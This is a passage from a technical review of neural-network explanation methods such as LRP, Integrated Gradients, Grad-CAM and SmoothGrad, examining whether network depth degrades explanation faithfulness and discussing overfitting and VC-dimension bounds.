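Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking explanation methods by how much randomising the network changes their heatmaps. Binder co-invented LRP, which does badly in such rankings, but this doesn't affect whether the objections are valid.

One objection is that noisy heatmaps can score well on the test. The similarity index depends on how strongly two heatmaps vary together. Two heatmaps of unrelated random numbers don't vary together, so they get an almost perfect score for being different, although neither explains anything. Gradient methods may therefore do well partly because their heatmaps are noisy.

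Another objection is that a network with randomised upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, because the skip connection carried much of the signal around that layer. Strong signals also tend to remain important. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a unit with random weights.

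They also compared the methods in a test that leaves the network intact and replaces parts of the image with a blurred copy, starting with the parts that the heatmap ranks highest. On three image networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which had done better under randomisation. They admit that blurring creates unnatural images and that other ways of altering images can give different results. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a heatmap responds at all to the network's weights.

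These are good reasons not to choose a method by its randomisation score, but they are a much weaker reply to the claim that some LRP rules lose information about the class. The proof about non-negative matrices doesn't depend on randomising weights, and neither do the comparisons between classes or between random relevance scores. Shared lower layers would explain some similarity between the heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel, but not why the positive-only rule makes them almost identical when other methods don't.

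Both sets of results can be right, because most ImageNet pictures show a single kind of object. A heatmap that highlights the only dog in a picture will probably do well in a test that blurs the highlighted parts, even if the heatmap for "cat" looks the same. Sixt and colleagues say that few people had noticed the problem partly because standard image collections lack competing objects.

### Too much noise or too little detail

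The simple LRP rule can produce very large scores, while the positive-only rule can lose information about the class. The LRP-γ rule lies between them. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance, so γ = 0 gives the simple rule and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule.

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, worked out how much this rule can enlarge the scores. For each layer, let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive input at any active unit. Ignoring signs, the total relevance can grow in that layer by a factor of at most

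1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

For the unit that receives 5 and −4.9, c is 0.98. With γ = 0 the factor is 99, which matches the 50 and −49 calculated above. With γ = 0.25 it falls to about 8.3.

The limit for a whole network is the product of the limits for its layers. Two layers with a limit of 99 each could enlarge the scores up to 9,801 times, and two with a limit of 8.3 each could enlarge them up to about 69 times. This is the clearest case of how an error could multiply with depth. These figures are only upper limits, however, and in a real network large positive and negative scores may cancel out as they pass down through the layers.

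Raising γ reduces the noise but again makes the heatmaps less sensitive to the class. On VGG-16, Maess and colleagues found noisy heatmaps at γ = 0.005 and smooth ones with little sensitivity to the class at γ = 0.3. Their combined measure of stability and sensitivity was highest at γ = 0.04 for both VGG-16 and a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits.

Pixel-flipping, a removal test, gave its best result on VGG-16 at γ = 0.3, where the heatmap hardly depended on the class. This supports the view that removal tests on pictures of single objects can miss the fault that Sixt and colleagues found. Anyone who uses LRP on a deep network has to choose γ, and the available tests give different best values.

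### Smoothing away what the network uses

Smoothing makes heatmaps easier to read, but it removes fine detail that the network may rely on. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much detail each method removes.

They treat a heatmap as a mixture of patterns, from broad patches to detail that changes from one pixel to the next. The frequency ω of a pattern is high if it changes over short distances, and S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's power at that frequency. Their measure of graininess, called expected frequency, is the average

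EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

If 90% of a heatmap's power is at frequency 1 and 10% is at frequency 10, its expected frequency is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

A method such as SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoother stand-in for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the stand-in's, summed over the data. Usually nobody can write down the stand-in, so they estimate the gap as the difference in expected frequency between the method's heatmap and the raw gradient. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

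They trained small convolutional networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Some used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Others used softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off the corner and becomes more like ReLU as β increases. These are the results, with β = 0.9 for softplus and all values multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
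|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |

Changing the activation function roughly halved the graininess of the raw gradient. This left SmoothGrad with little to remove, so its gap almost disappeared. On larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap, at 0.130 on a ResNet-50 and 0.041 on a vision transformer.

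To make the comparison fair, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each Imagenette network once it reached 60% accuracy on validation images. When they trained without this limit, the networks with smoother activations were less accurate.

A large gap is good evidence that a method has removed detail from the gradient, but a small gap doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful. Expected frequency ignores where a pattern lies, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But if someone moved a heatmap sideways so that its bright area missed the dog, its expected frequency would stay the same, so a badly wrong heatmap can have a gap of zero. Integrated Gradients also has a tiny gap in the table, although it can give a feature full credit where the gradient gives it none. The measure also uses the raw gradient as its standard, which not everyone would accept.

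### Why depth barely mattered in trained networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained Imagenette networks of different depths to test whether deeper networks have grainier gradients. The mix of broad and fine patterns in the gradients hardly changed with depth. They note that this agrees with earlier theoretical work on how depth affects ReLU networks. Grainier gradients would need more smoothing, which would make the explanations less faithful.

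Other design choices made more difference. Networks with ReLU had more fine detail in their gradients than networks with smoother activations. Batch normalisation generally increased this detail greatly, and skip connections increased it slightly.

This is compatible with the finding by Balduzzi and colleagues that gradients come to resemble white noise as layers are added. They compared gradients at different inputs, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the pixels within the gradient for a single input.

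Gradients can be the same for different inputs even when the heatmaps are grainy. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so the gradients for any two inputs are perfectly correlated. But if its weights alternate between 1 and −1 across the image, like the squares of a chessboard, its heatmap is as grainy as possible. Conversely, a network could produce a smooth heatmap for every image but a completely different one for each frame of a video.

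Another difference is that the decay rates describe networks with random weights, while the Imagenette networks had learned to classify images, though not very well. If training reduces shattering, as Balduzzi and colleagues expected, it may also reduce the differences between depths.

The Imagenette networks were also shallow by current standards. The main experiments used five layers, and those on two other sets of small images used three or four. The correlation between gradients should fall from 0.125 with three layers to 0.03 with five, according to the formula for random weights. Depth could therefore have a strong effect even in small networks, but the experiments provide little evidence about networks with 50 or 100 layers.

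The results for batch normalisation are fairly consistent. In random networks without skip connections, it made different inputs switch on less similar sets of units, which shatters the gradient. In the trained networks, it added fine detail. The results for skip connections are harder to reconcile, because they made gradients at different inputs more alike but slightly increased the fine detail within each heatmap. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave this question to future research. Answering it would require taking both measurements on the same trained networks at many depths.

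The noise in a gradient heatmap depends on more than the number of layers in the network. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares heatmaps from ResNet-50 networks that had the same depth but were trained in different ways. Ordinary training produced a noisy heatmap, while adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, could produce a sparse one with most of the noise gone. A less noisy heatmap is not necessarily more faithful, so researchers have to test faithfulness separately.

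## What experiments find when depth changes

Researchers have tested in several ways whether explanations get worse as networks get deeper. Some added layers to a small network, some compared networks of different sizes or designs, and some kept the network fixed and varied how much of it they explained. The results disagree, partly because the studies measured different things and partly because most changed other things besides depth.

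### Sign errors in text classifiers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran an early, direct test in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They asked whether an explanation at least gets the direction of a feature's effect right. For each prediction, they removed the word with the largest absolute score. If that score was positive, the model's confidence should fall. If the confidence rises instead, the sign is wrong.

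Suppose a model gives a review an 80% probability of being negative, and the explanation gives its largest score, +0.6, to the word "horrible". The positive sign is right if removing the word lowers that probability to 50%, but misleading if removing it raises the probability to 85%, because the word was then counting against the prediction. Liu and colleagues removed words in three ways and averaged the results, because any one way might produce sentences that the model handles poorly.

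Researchers built four small text classifiers. Each used either a recurrent or a convolutional network to process the words and one of two attention mechanisms to weight them. The researchers then added nonlinear layers and tested the models on two sets of texts rated by people from 1 to 5: Yelp, with 650,000 training examples, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with 6,355. On both, almost every explanation method made more sign errors as the number of layers grew.

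This is good evidence for the shallow-model argument, because the data and the basic design stayed the same while the number of layers increased. But the error rates appear only in a plot that averages the four classifiers, and Liu and colleagues give no accuracies for the deeper versions. Overfitting caused by the extra layers could have contributed to the errors. The test also checks only one word per explanation.

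Depth is not the only thing that affects the error rate. Integrated Gradients got the sign wrong in 4% of cases on BUTD, a larger model that answers questions about photographs, but in 23% of cases on one of the small convolutional text classifiers. The tasks were different, and BUTD has an advantage because a separate network first finds the objects in the photograph and describes each one with a list of numbers. The explanation starts from those descriptions, so it doesn't have to work back through the layers that turned pixels into objects.

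Liu and colleagues also compared these simpler attention models with two transformers. The percentages of sign errors, averaged over models and datasets, were:

| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |

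The gap looks enormous, but the transformers only answered questions about photographs, while the averages for the simpler models also cover several text tasks.

Another possible, less worrying cause of a high error rate is that the model spreads its reliance over many features. Removing one of them then hardly changes its confidence, and the direction of such a small change is close to random. Removing the features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered confidence by an average of 0.12 in the transformers and 0.37 in the simpler models. The smaller drop could mean that the method ranked the transformers' features badly, or that the transformers did not depend much on any small group of features.

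The choice of explanation method also made a large difference. Attention weights are never negative, so they have the wrong sign whenever the top word counts against the prediction. On Yelp, multiplying the weights by their gradients cut sign errors from 31% to 2%.

### Image networks from 18 to 201 layers

Cedro and Chlebus compared image networks of different depths within the same family. They trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers and DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201, each from three random starts. They also fine-tuned four networks that other researchers had already trained on large image collections: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers.

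The researchers used 4,369 chest X-rays from a Covid collection, 7,390 photographs of pets and 12,047 X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs. They explained 200 test images for each trained network with five methods: the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and records how the output changes.

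These are some of the localisation scores for the networks trained from scratch. The last row gives the score expected from a random heatmap.

| Network | Covid: Integrated Gradients | Covid: Grad-CAM | Pets: Integrated Gradients | Pets: Grad-CAM | Collapsed lung: Integrated Gradients | Collapsed lung: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.228 | 0.258 | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
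| ResNet-34 | 0.235 | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.360 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.214 | 0.229 | 0.339 | 0.373 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.348 | 0.411 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.357 | 0.383 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.226 | 0.285 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.210 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Random heatmap | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

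Integrated Gradients scored almost the same at every depth on the pet images. Grad-CAM improved with depth for the DenseNets on the Covid X-rays, from 0.221 to 0.323, but on the pet images the 169-layer DenseNet scored best and the deepest scored worst. With Grad-CAM, ResNet-101 scored higher than ResNet-18 on the pet images and slightly lower on the Covid X-rays. The larger vision transformer scored lower than the smaller one on the pet images with four of the five methods.

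Many of these heatmap scores are not far above chance, especially for collapsed lungs. The networks still detected that condition fairly well, scoring between 0.77 and 0.87 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the marked regions, in which case even a faithful heatmap would score badly.

### What the significance tests add

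Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of whether network size mattered, across three network families, three datasets, five explanation methods and two measures. The second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive attribution that falls inside the mask and the share of negative attribution that falls outside it.

After correction for multiple testing, 42 of the 90 tests showed a significant difference. The largest network came first in 11 of those, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31.

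Cedro and Chlebus stress that the largest network won only 12% of the comparisons, but that figure includes tests with no winner. Among the tests with a significant result, it won 26%. If size had no effect on the ranking, the largest network would be expected to win a quarter of the comparisons among four ResNets, a third among three DenseNets and half between two transformers. The largest networks therefore did only slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence against expecting a deeper network to localise better, but weak evidence that shallower networks localise better.

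The differences were also mostly small. For Grad-CAM on the Covid X-rays, where the DenseNets' scores differed most, depth accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the ranked scores.

The tests have two other weaknesses. With the three gradient-based methods, every network scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on Dual-Polarity Precision, where 0.5 is chance, so 27 of the 90 tests in effect compare one chance-level score with another. The tests also treat 600 images as independent evidence, although the results come from only three trained networks of each kind, so a few lucky or unlucky training runs could produce a significant difference.

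An important strength of the study is that all the networks trained from scratch were almost equally accurate on the pets and the Covid X-rays, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to have hidden a large effect of depth.

Pretraining had mixed effects. Of 60 tests, 30 showed a significant difference, with 15 favoring the pretrained networks and 15 favoring those trained from scratch. But the pretrained DenseNet did not fully learn two of the three tasks. The pretrained ResNet-50 scored higher in eight of its 12 significant tests, including all four on the pets. Pretraining raised its Grad-CAM score on the pets from 0.373 to 0.458, a bigger improvement than going from 18 layers to 101.

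The deeper networks did better on one other check. When Cedro and Chlebus replaced the weights of ten random layers, the heatmaps of ResNet-101 changed more than those of ResNet-18 with every method except Grad-CAM. For the raw gradient, the change was 0.89 for ResNet-101 and 0.79 for ResNet-18, where 1 means that the old and new heatmaps were unrelated. They took this to mean that the deeper network's explanations depend more on what it learned. It might equally mean that the heatmaps were noisier, since Binder and colleagues showed that noise does well on such tests. The comparison is also uneven, because ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 but only a tenth of ResNet-101.

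### Comparing different designs

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, but they compared three designs rather than three depths of one design. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet50 adds skip connections, and ConvNeXt-Tiny uses design elements from transformers. The researchers trained each design on ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They analysed three of those sets, using ten versions of each design per set, saved at different stages of training. The resulting 90 models had accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

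They explained these models with Grad-CAM and CRAFT. CRAFT looks for recurring patterns, or concepts, in the output of the last convolutional layer and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. To test CRAFT, they removed the most important concepts first and measured how the prediction changed. They also retrained models without those concepts and measured the models' performance.

On both tests, CRAFT's scores rose as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate, while VGG16's stayed low. A third test measured how well the importance scores correlated with the effect of removing features. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three networks, for either CRAFT or Grad-CAM. The evidence for more faithful explanations in the complex designs therefore comes from one explanation method and two of the three tests.

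Even those two tests can be interpreted in other ways. A network that is right only 10% of the time may have low confidence in its predictions, so removing a concept may barely change them, however well CRAFT has ranked the concepts. This could explain part of the rise during training.

The difference between the designs may arise because CRAFT explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer. In its standard form, VGG16 has three fully connected layers after that point, while ResNet50 averages its feature maps and applies one. The explanation therefore has to cover more layers in VGG16, even though VGG16 is supposedly the simpler network. VGG16 also has by far the most parameters, about 138 million in its standard form compared with about 26 million for ResNet50. If CRAFT does work less well on VGG16, that would not be evidence against depth.

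The study's summary is also inconsistent with its detailed results. In the introduction, Göller and colleagues write that explanations of the complex networks depended more on the learned weights as training went on. In the results section, they report that CRAFT's explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny came to depend on them less. ConvNeXt-Tiny did best on average, but ResNet50 and VGG16 did poorly. The same test gave no useful result for Grad-CAM.

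They similarly write that explanations of the complex networks were more stable under slight changes to the image, but in their results, stability got worse or stayed about the same as accuracy rose. VGG16 was the least stable with Grad-CAM and ConvNeXt-Tiny the most, while with CRAFT the order was reversed. VGG16 did have the simplest Grad-CAM heatmaps, with relevance concentrated in fewer places.

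A comparison on breast ultrasound images found even less of a pattern. In *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Thanusanth, Thuseethan and colleagues (2026) applied nine explanation methods to nine networks. One of their measures, the pointing game, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the lesion that experts outlined. Averaged over the nine methods, this share was 39% for MobileNetV2 and 32% for ShuffleNet, both designed to be small, compared with 29% for ResNet50 and 27% for DenseNet.

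Thanusanth and colleagues describe the small networks' explanations as having lower scores, but in their results MobileNetV2 scored higher than ResNet50 on the pointing game with seven of the nine methods. MobileNetV2 has about as many layers as ResNet50 but far fewer parameters, so this result doesn't favor shallow networks.

The explanation method affected the pointing score more than the network did. On ResNet50 alone, it ranged from 6% for LIME to 53% for SHAP. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, averaged 30%, and the least accurate, MobileViT, averaged 36%. All the pointing scores are multiples of 1/68, so the test probably used only 68 images, too few for small differences between networks to mean much.

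### Explaining more or less of the same network

When experiments compare separate networks, the networks may have learned different things. Rao, Böhle and Schiele avoided this problem in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by using one fixed network and varying how many of its layers the explanation had to pass through.

Popular methods differ in how much of the network they explain. Integrated Gradients usually goes back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and explains only the short part of the network above it. When Grad-CAM produces a tidier heatmap, it may be because this shorter part is easier to explain.

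To make the comparison fair, they divided the network f into two parts:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

The method treats the lower layers, f_pre, as fixed preprocessing and explains only the upper layers, f_explain. In a network with 20 layers, an explanation in terms of layer 15's output covers only the last five layers. Moving the dividing line changes the depth of the explanation but leaves the weights, predictions and images unchanged.

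One test of attribution methods uses grids of four photographs, each from a different class and each recognised by the network with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 25%. The first experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) added deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152.

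When Integrated Gradients started from the pixels, positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. The scores improved steadily as the starting layer moved towards the output. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM, and so did the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient. Grad-CAM did badly except near the end of the network. Rao and colleagues found the same trends in all seven networks they tested.

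This is the strongest evidence that common explanation methods get worse as they cross more layers, because neither accuracy nor training can account for the difference. However, the resolution also changes. The last convolutional layer produces a coarse map that has to be enlarged to the size of the image, so it has less room for pixel-sized noise.

Rao and colleagues blurred the heatmaps to test how much of the problem was fine noise. On VGG11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients heatmaps, computed at the input pixels, localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. Much of the useful information was therefore still present in heatmaps computed through the whole network, but noise had obscured it.

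Blurring helped Integrated Gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet-18, but it helped the input-times-gradient method only on VGG11. The latter benefit disappeared when the researchers used a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 also has. The same number of layers can thus degrade explanations by different amounts, depending on what the layers contain.

### A good score without a full explanation

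LRP was the exception to the trend. With a rule that counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, it localised well from every starting point, including the pixels. Taken alone, this result suggests that LRP can trace a prediction back through a deep network without losing information.

Rao and colleagues give a less flattering explanation. If a method ignores negative contributions as it works back from the output, the signs it assigns near the output stay the same all the way to the input. A heatmap that points to the right photograph at the last convolutional layer will therefore still do so at the pixels, even if the method has left out much of what the layers in between compute. When Rao and colleagues gave positive contributions little or no extra weight (γ of 0.01 or less), LRP localised poorly, especially at the pixels. Their explanation agrees with Sixt and colleagues'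 finding that the positive-only rule gradually loses information about the class.

Another of Rao and colleagues' tests shows how much localisation and faithfulness can differ. They cut connections in the network so that each photograph in the grid could affect only its own output, which meant that any attribution to another photograph was certainly wrong. Integrated Gradients produced almost no such errors at any layer. Grad-CAM produced them when two photographs showed the same class, because it highlighted both even though only one could affect the output.

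So a method with messy heatmaps passed a basic test of faithfulness that a method with tidy heatmaps failed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the test does not check whether the scores within the right photograph are correct.

Stopping at a late layer makes an explanation easier to produce but leaves more of the network unexplained. The explanation may show that the upper-left part of a feature map mattered without showing which pixels produced the values there. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a network used the lung or a label printed beside it. Someone who needs to know which texture or edge the network used has to trace the explanation back to the input pixels.

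The total number of layers in a network may also matter less than the number an explanation is traced back through. In Böhle and colleagues' grid test, Integrated Gradients traced back to the pixels in both networks and did slightly better on an ordinary ResNet-152 than on ResNet-18. The 134 extra layers did no visible harm to the explanations, perhaps because 18 layers were enough to cause most of the damage, or because skip connections let much of the signal bypass the additional layers.

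### Comparing the studies

| Study | What changed | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Layers added to small text classifiers | Sign errors | More errors with more layers for almost every method | No accuracies for the deeper versions |
| Cedro and Chlebus | Size within three families of image networks | Localisation | No consistent effect; largest network best in 11 of 90 tests | A low score may reflect what the network uses |
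| Göller and colleagues | Three designs at ten stages of training | Faithfulness, stability, simplicity and dependence on weights | CRAFT did better on the complex designs in two of three faithfulness tests | Design, size and layers crossed all differ |
| Thanusanth and colleagues | Nine designs | Localisation | No clear order by depth or size | Probably only 68 test images |
| Rao and colleagues | Layers crossed within a fixed network | Localisation | Gradient methods worse when they cross more layers; some versions of LRP unaffected | Resolution changes as well |

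Only Liu and colleagues started with models that most researchers would call shallow. The smallest networks in the other studies have between 11 and about 50 layers, so those studies mostly compare deep networks with deeper ones. Their results can help someone choose between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, but not decide whether to use a logistic regression instead.

The first few layers may cause most of the loss in reliability. In Balduzzi and colleagues' formula for plain networks with random weights, the correlation between gradients at different inputs halves with each layer, so only about 0.000004 is left after 18 layers. If trained networks behaved at all like this, an experiment that began at 18 layers would find almost no further decline, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that depth has no effect.

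### What else changes along with depth

The most obvious complication is that networks of different depths may also differ in accuracy. Göller and colleagues' scores changed a great deal as the same network learned, so comparing a well-trained deep network with a poorly trained shallow one could make depth look helpful when the difference came from training. Comparing equally accurate networks avoids this problem, but they can still differ in other ways. For example, two networks can both recognise 95% of dogs even if one of them relies on the grass around the dog rather than the dog itself.

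The number of parameters usually rises with depth. ResNet-101 has almost four times as many as ResNet-18, so even Cedro and Chlebus's comparison within a family does not isolate depth. The block design also changes, from two layers per block in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 to three in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that activation functions, batch normalisation and skip connections can also affect a heatmap. Comparing VGG16 with ResNet50 therefore cannot show which of their many differences caused their heatmaps to differ.

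An explanation method that stops partway back through a network can completely hide the effect of depth. Grad-CAM normally stops at the last convolutional layer, whether the network has 18 layers or 101. Nearly all the additional layers come before it, so Grad-CAM doesn't pass back through them. It could work equally well on both networks even if every added layer made it harder to trace the prediction back to the pixels. Both methods in Göller and colleagues' study have this limitation.

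The ranking of explanation methods can reverse from one task to another. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 brain scans to create prediction tasks with known answers. For example, they adjusted a measurement of one brain region so that only that region carried information about it, then trained a 50-layer network to predict the adjusted measurement. Deleting the region from the scans made the network's predictions almost worthless, which confirmed that the information was in that region.

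Siegel and colleagues found that on brain scans, SmoothGrad consistently found the right regions, while Grad-CAM often missed them and LRP highlighted large areas unrelated to the task. On ordinary photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM scored well and SmoothGrad did worse. These results suggest that a trend found on photographs of dogs may not hold for brain scans, although the study did not examine the effect of depth.

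Removal tests also have the problem of creating unnatural images. If these images disrupted the predictions of deep networks more than those of shallow ones, the tests would give the networks different scores even when their explanations were equally good.

To allow for this, Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, compares each heatmap with one made for a different image by the same method. The procedure removes pixels until the network changes its decision and records how much of the image's signal has gone:

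e = 1 − ‖x_removed‖ / ‖x‖

Here x is the original image, x_removed is what is left of it after removal, and the bars measure the overall strength of the pixel values. Suppose the procedure removes the least important pixels first. If it can remove 60% of the signal before the decision changes using the image's own heatmap, but only 45% using a heatmap from another image, the image's own heatmap is better by 0.15. Both heatmaps have similar textures and create similar holes, so the difference mostly reflects how accurate the explanation is for this image. None of the five studies in the table used this control.

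### A test that would isolate depth

A convincing experiment would begin with data for which researchers know the right explanation. Siegel and colleagues' brain measurements are one option. Another is a table with few enough features to calculate exact Shapley values; eight features, for example, have only 256 subsets. The researchers would then train models with zero, one, two, four and so on up to perhaps 64 hidden layers, all with the same activation function and normalisation.

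An experiment to isolate the effect of depth would need two series of networks. In the first, every hidden layer would have the same width, so adding layers would also add parameters. In the second, the layers would get narrower as their number grew, to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. For example, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units has 200², or 40,000, weights between those layers, and one with five hidden layers of 100 units also has 40,000, in four sets of 100². If explanations became less accurate with depth in both series, neither the extra parameters nor the narrower layers could easily account for it.

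The researchers would also have to stop training every model at the same accuracy. A linear model may never reach that accuracy if the task depends on interactions between features, so they would need at least one task that a linear model can learn well. On harder tasks, the shallowest model in the comparison would have to have one hidden layer.

The researchers would run each explanation method all the way back to the input and compare its scores with the exact ones. They would train many networks at each depth and treat each network, not each image, as one observation. It would help to repeat the experiment with skip connections, which may let a signal cross 50 layers with less damage than in a plain ten-layer network.

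Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Sun and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with exact answers, but all their ReLU networks had two layers. Mehrpanah and colleagues varied depth and stopped training at the same accuracy, but they measured how grainy the gradients were, not whether an explanation was right. Wang and colleagues came closest. They compared explanations from a shallow and a deep network of similar accuracy with known Shapley values, and found larger errors in the deep one. But those networks were specially designed to produce their own explanations, so the result does not show how standard methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients would perform as an ordinary network gets deeper.

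## Overfitting and generalisation when data are limited

People often conflate two reasons for preferring shallow models: that they are easier to explain, and that they predict new cases better when trained on few examples. *Implementing Machine Learning in Interventional Cardiology* (Ben Ali, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2021) includes a table for heart specialists that lists deep fully connected networks as needing a lot of data, overfitting easily and being hard to interpret. The paper also notes that people have praised shallow networks for generalising well.

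Limiting overfitting and being easy to interpret are separate reasons to choose a shallow model. The paper's table lists support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, as limiting overfitting but being hard to interpret. A hospital with records of 80 patients might therefore have a good reason to choose a shallow model even if every deep network came with a perfect explanation.

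### Rigidity and variance

The classical argument divides a model's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

No model can predict the noise in the data. Bias is the error that comes from a model being too rigid to express the true relation, and variance is the error that comes from fitting chance patterns in the training sample.

Suppose a dataset has n patients, half from each of two hospitals. Patients stay 10 days on average at one hospital and 12 at the other, and individual stays vary around these averages with a variance of 25. A rigid model ignores the hospital and predicts the average over all n patients. On average, its prediction is off by one day at each hospital however large n is, so its squared bias is 1. Its variance is 25/n. A flexible model uses a separate average for each hospital. It has no bias, but each average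 comes from only n/2 patients, so its variance is 50/n.

With 10 patients, the rigid model adds 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 to the noise and the flexible model adds 5. With 100 patients, the rigid model adds 1.25 and the flexible model adds 0.5. The rigid model predicts better with fewer than 25 patients, even though it is wrong about the hospitals. With enough data, the flexible model predicts better, as the deep network did on nearly a million RNA positions in the branchpoint study.

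### A capacity bound for ReLU networks

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC-dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it cannot do this for any four points. At the corners of a square, for example, it fails when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. A linear model with d features has a VC-dimension of d + 1.

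The upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data scales roughly as √(VC-dimension/n), where n is the number of training examples. A model class with five times the VC-dimension therefore needs about five times as many examples for the same guarantee.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how this depends on depth. For ReLU networks with W weights and biases and L layers, the largest VC-dimension lies between

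c · W · L · log(W/L) and C · W · L · log W

where c and C are constants. If W stays fixed and L goes from 2 to 10, the upper limit rises fivefold. The lower limit rises a little less, by about four times for a network with 10,000 weights.

Their proof shows how layers can add capacity without adding weights. The network stores many labels in the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time, so a deeper network can extract more labels from the same weight. This requires units with sloping outputs, because the VC-dimension doesn't depend on depth when units output only fixed values, such as 0 or 1.

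This argument for shallow models is sound in the worst case. But it counts everything that some setting of the weights could do, and nothing in ordinary training particularly favours storing labels in the low-order digits of a weight.

### Why the bound predicts real networks poorly

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. The networks had nothing to learn except the list of labels, and they learned it almost perfectly. Two of their networks had only fully connected layers, and these results are without any penalty on the weights:

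| Network | Parameters | W · L · log W | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 34 million | 99.3% | 50.5% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 million | 100% | 52.4% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a bound that grows with either capacity figure gives no useful guarantee. The deeper network has three times the capacity of the shallower one under the formula, yet it did slightly better on new images. A convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters reached 85.8% accuracy on new images even though it could also memorise random labels, so its design mattered far more than its capacity.

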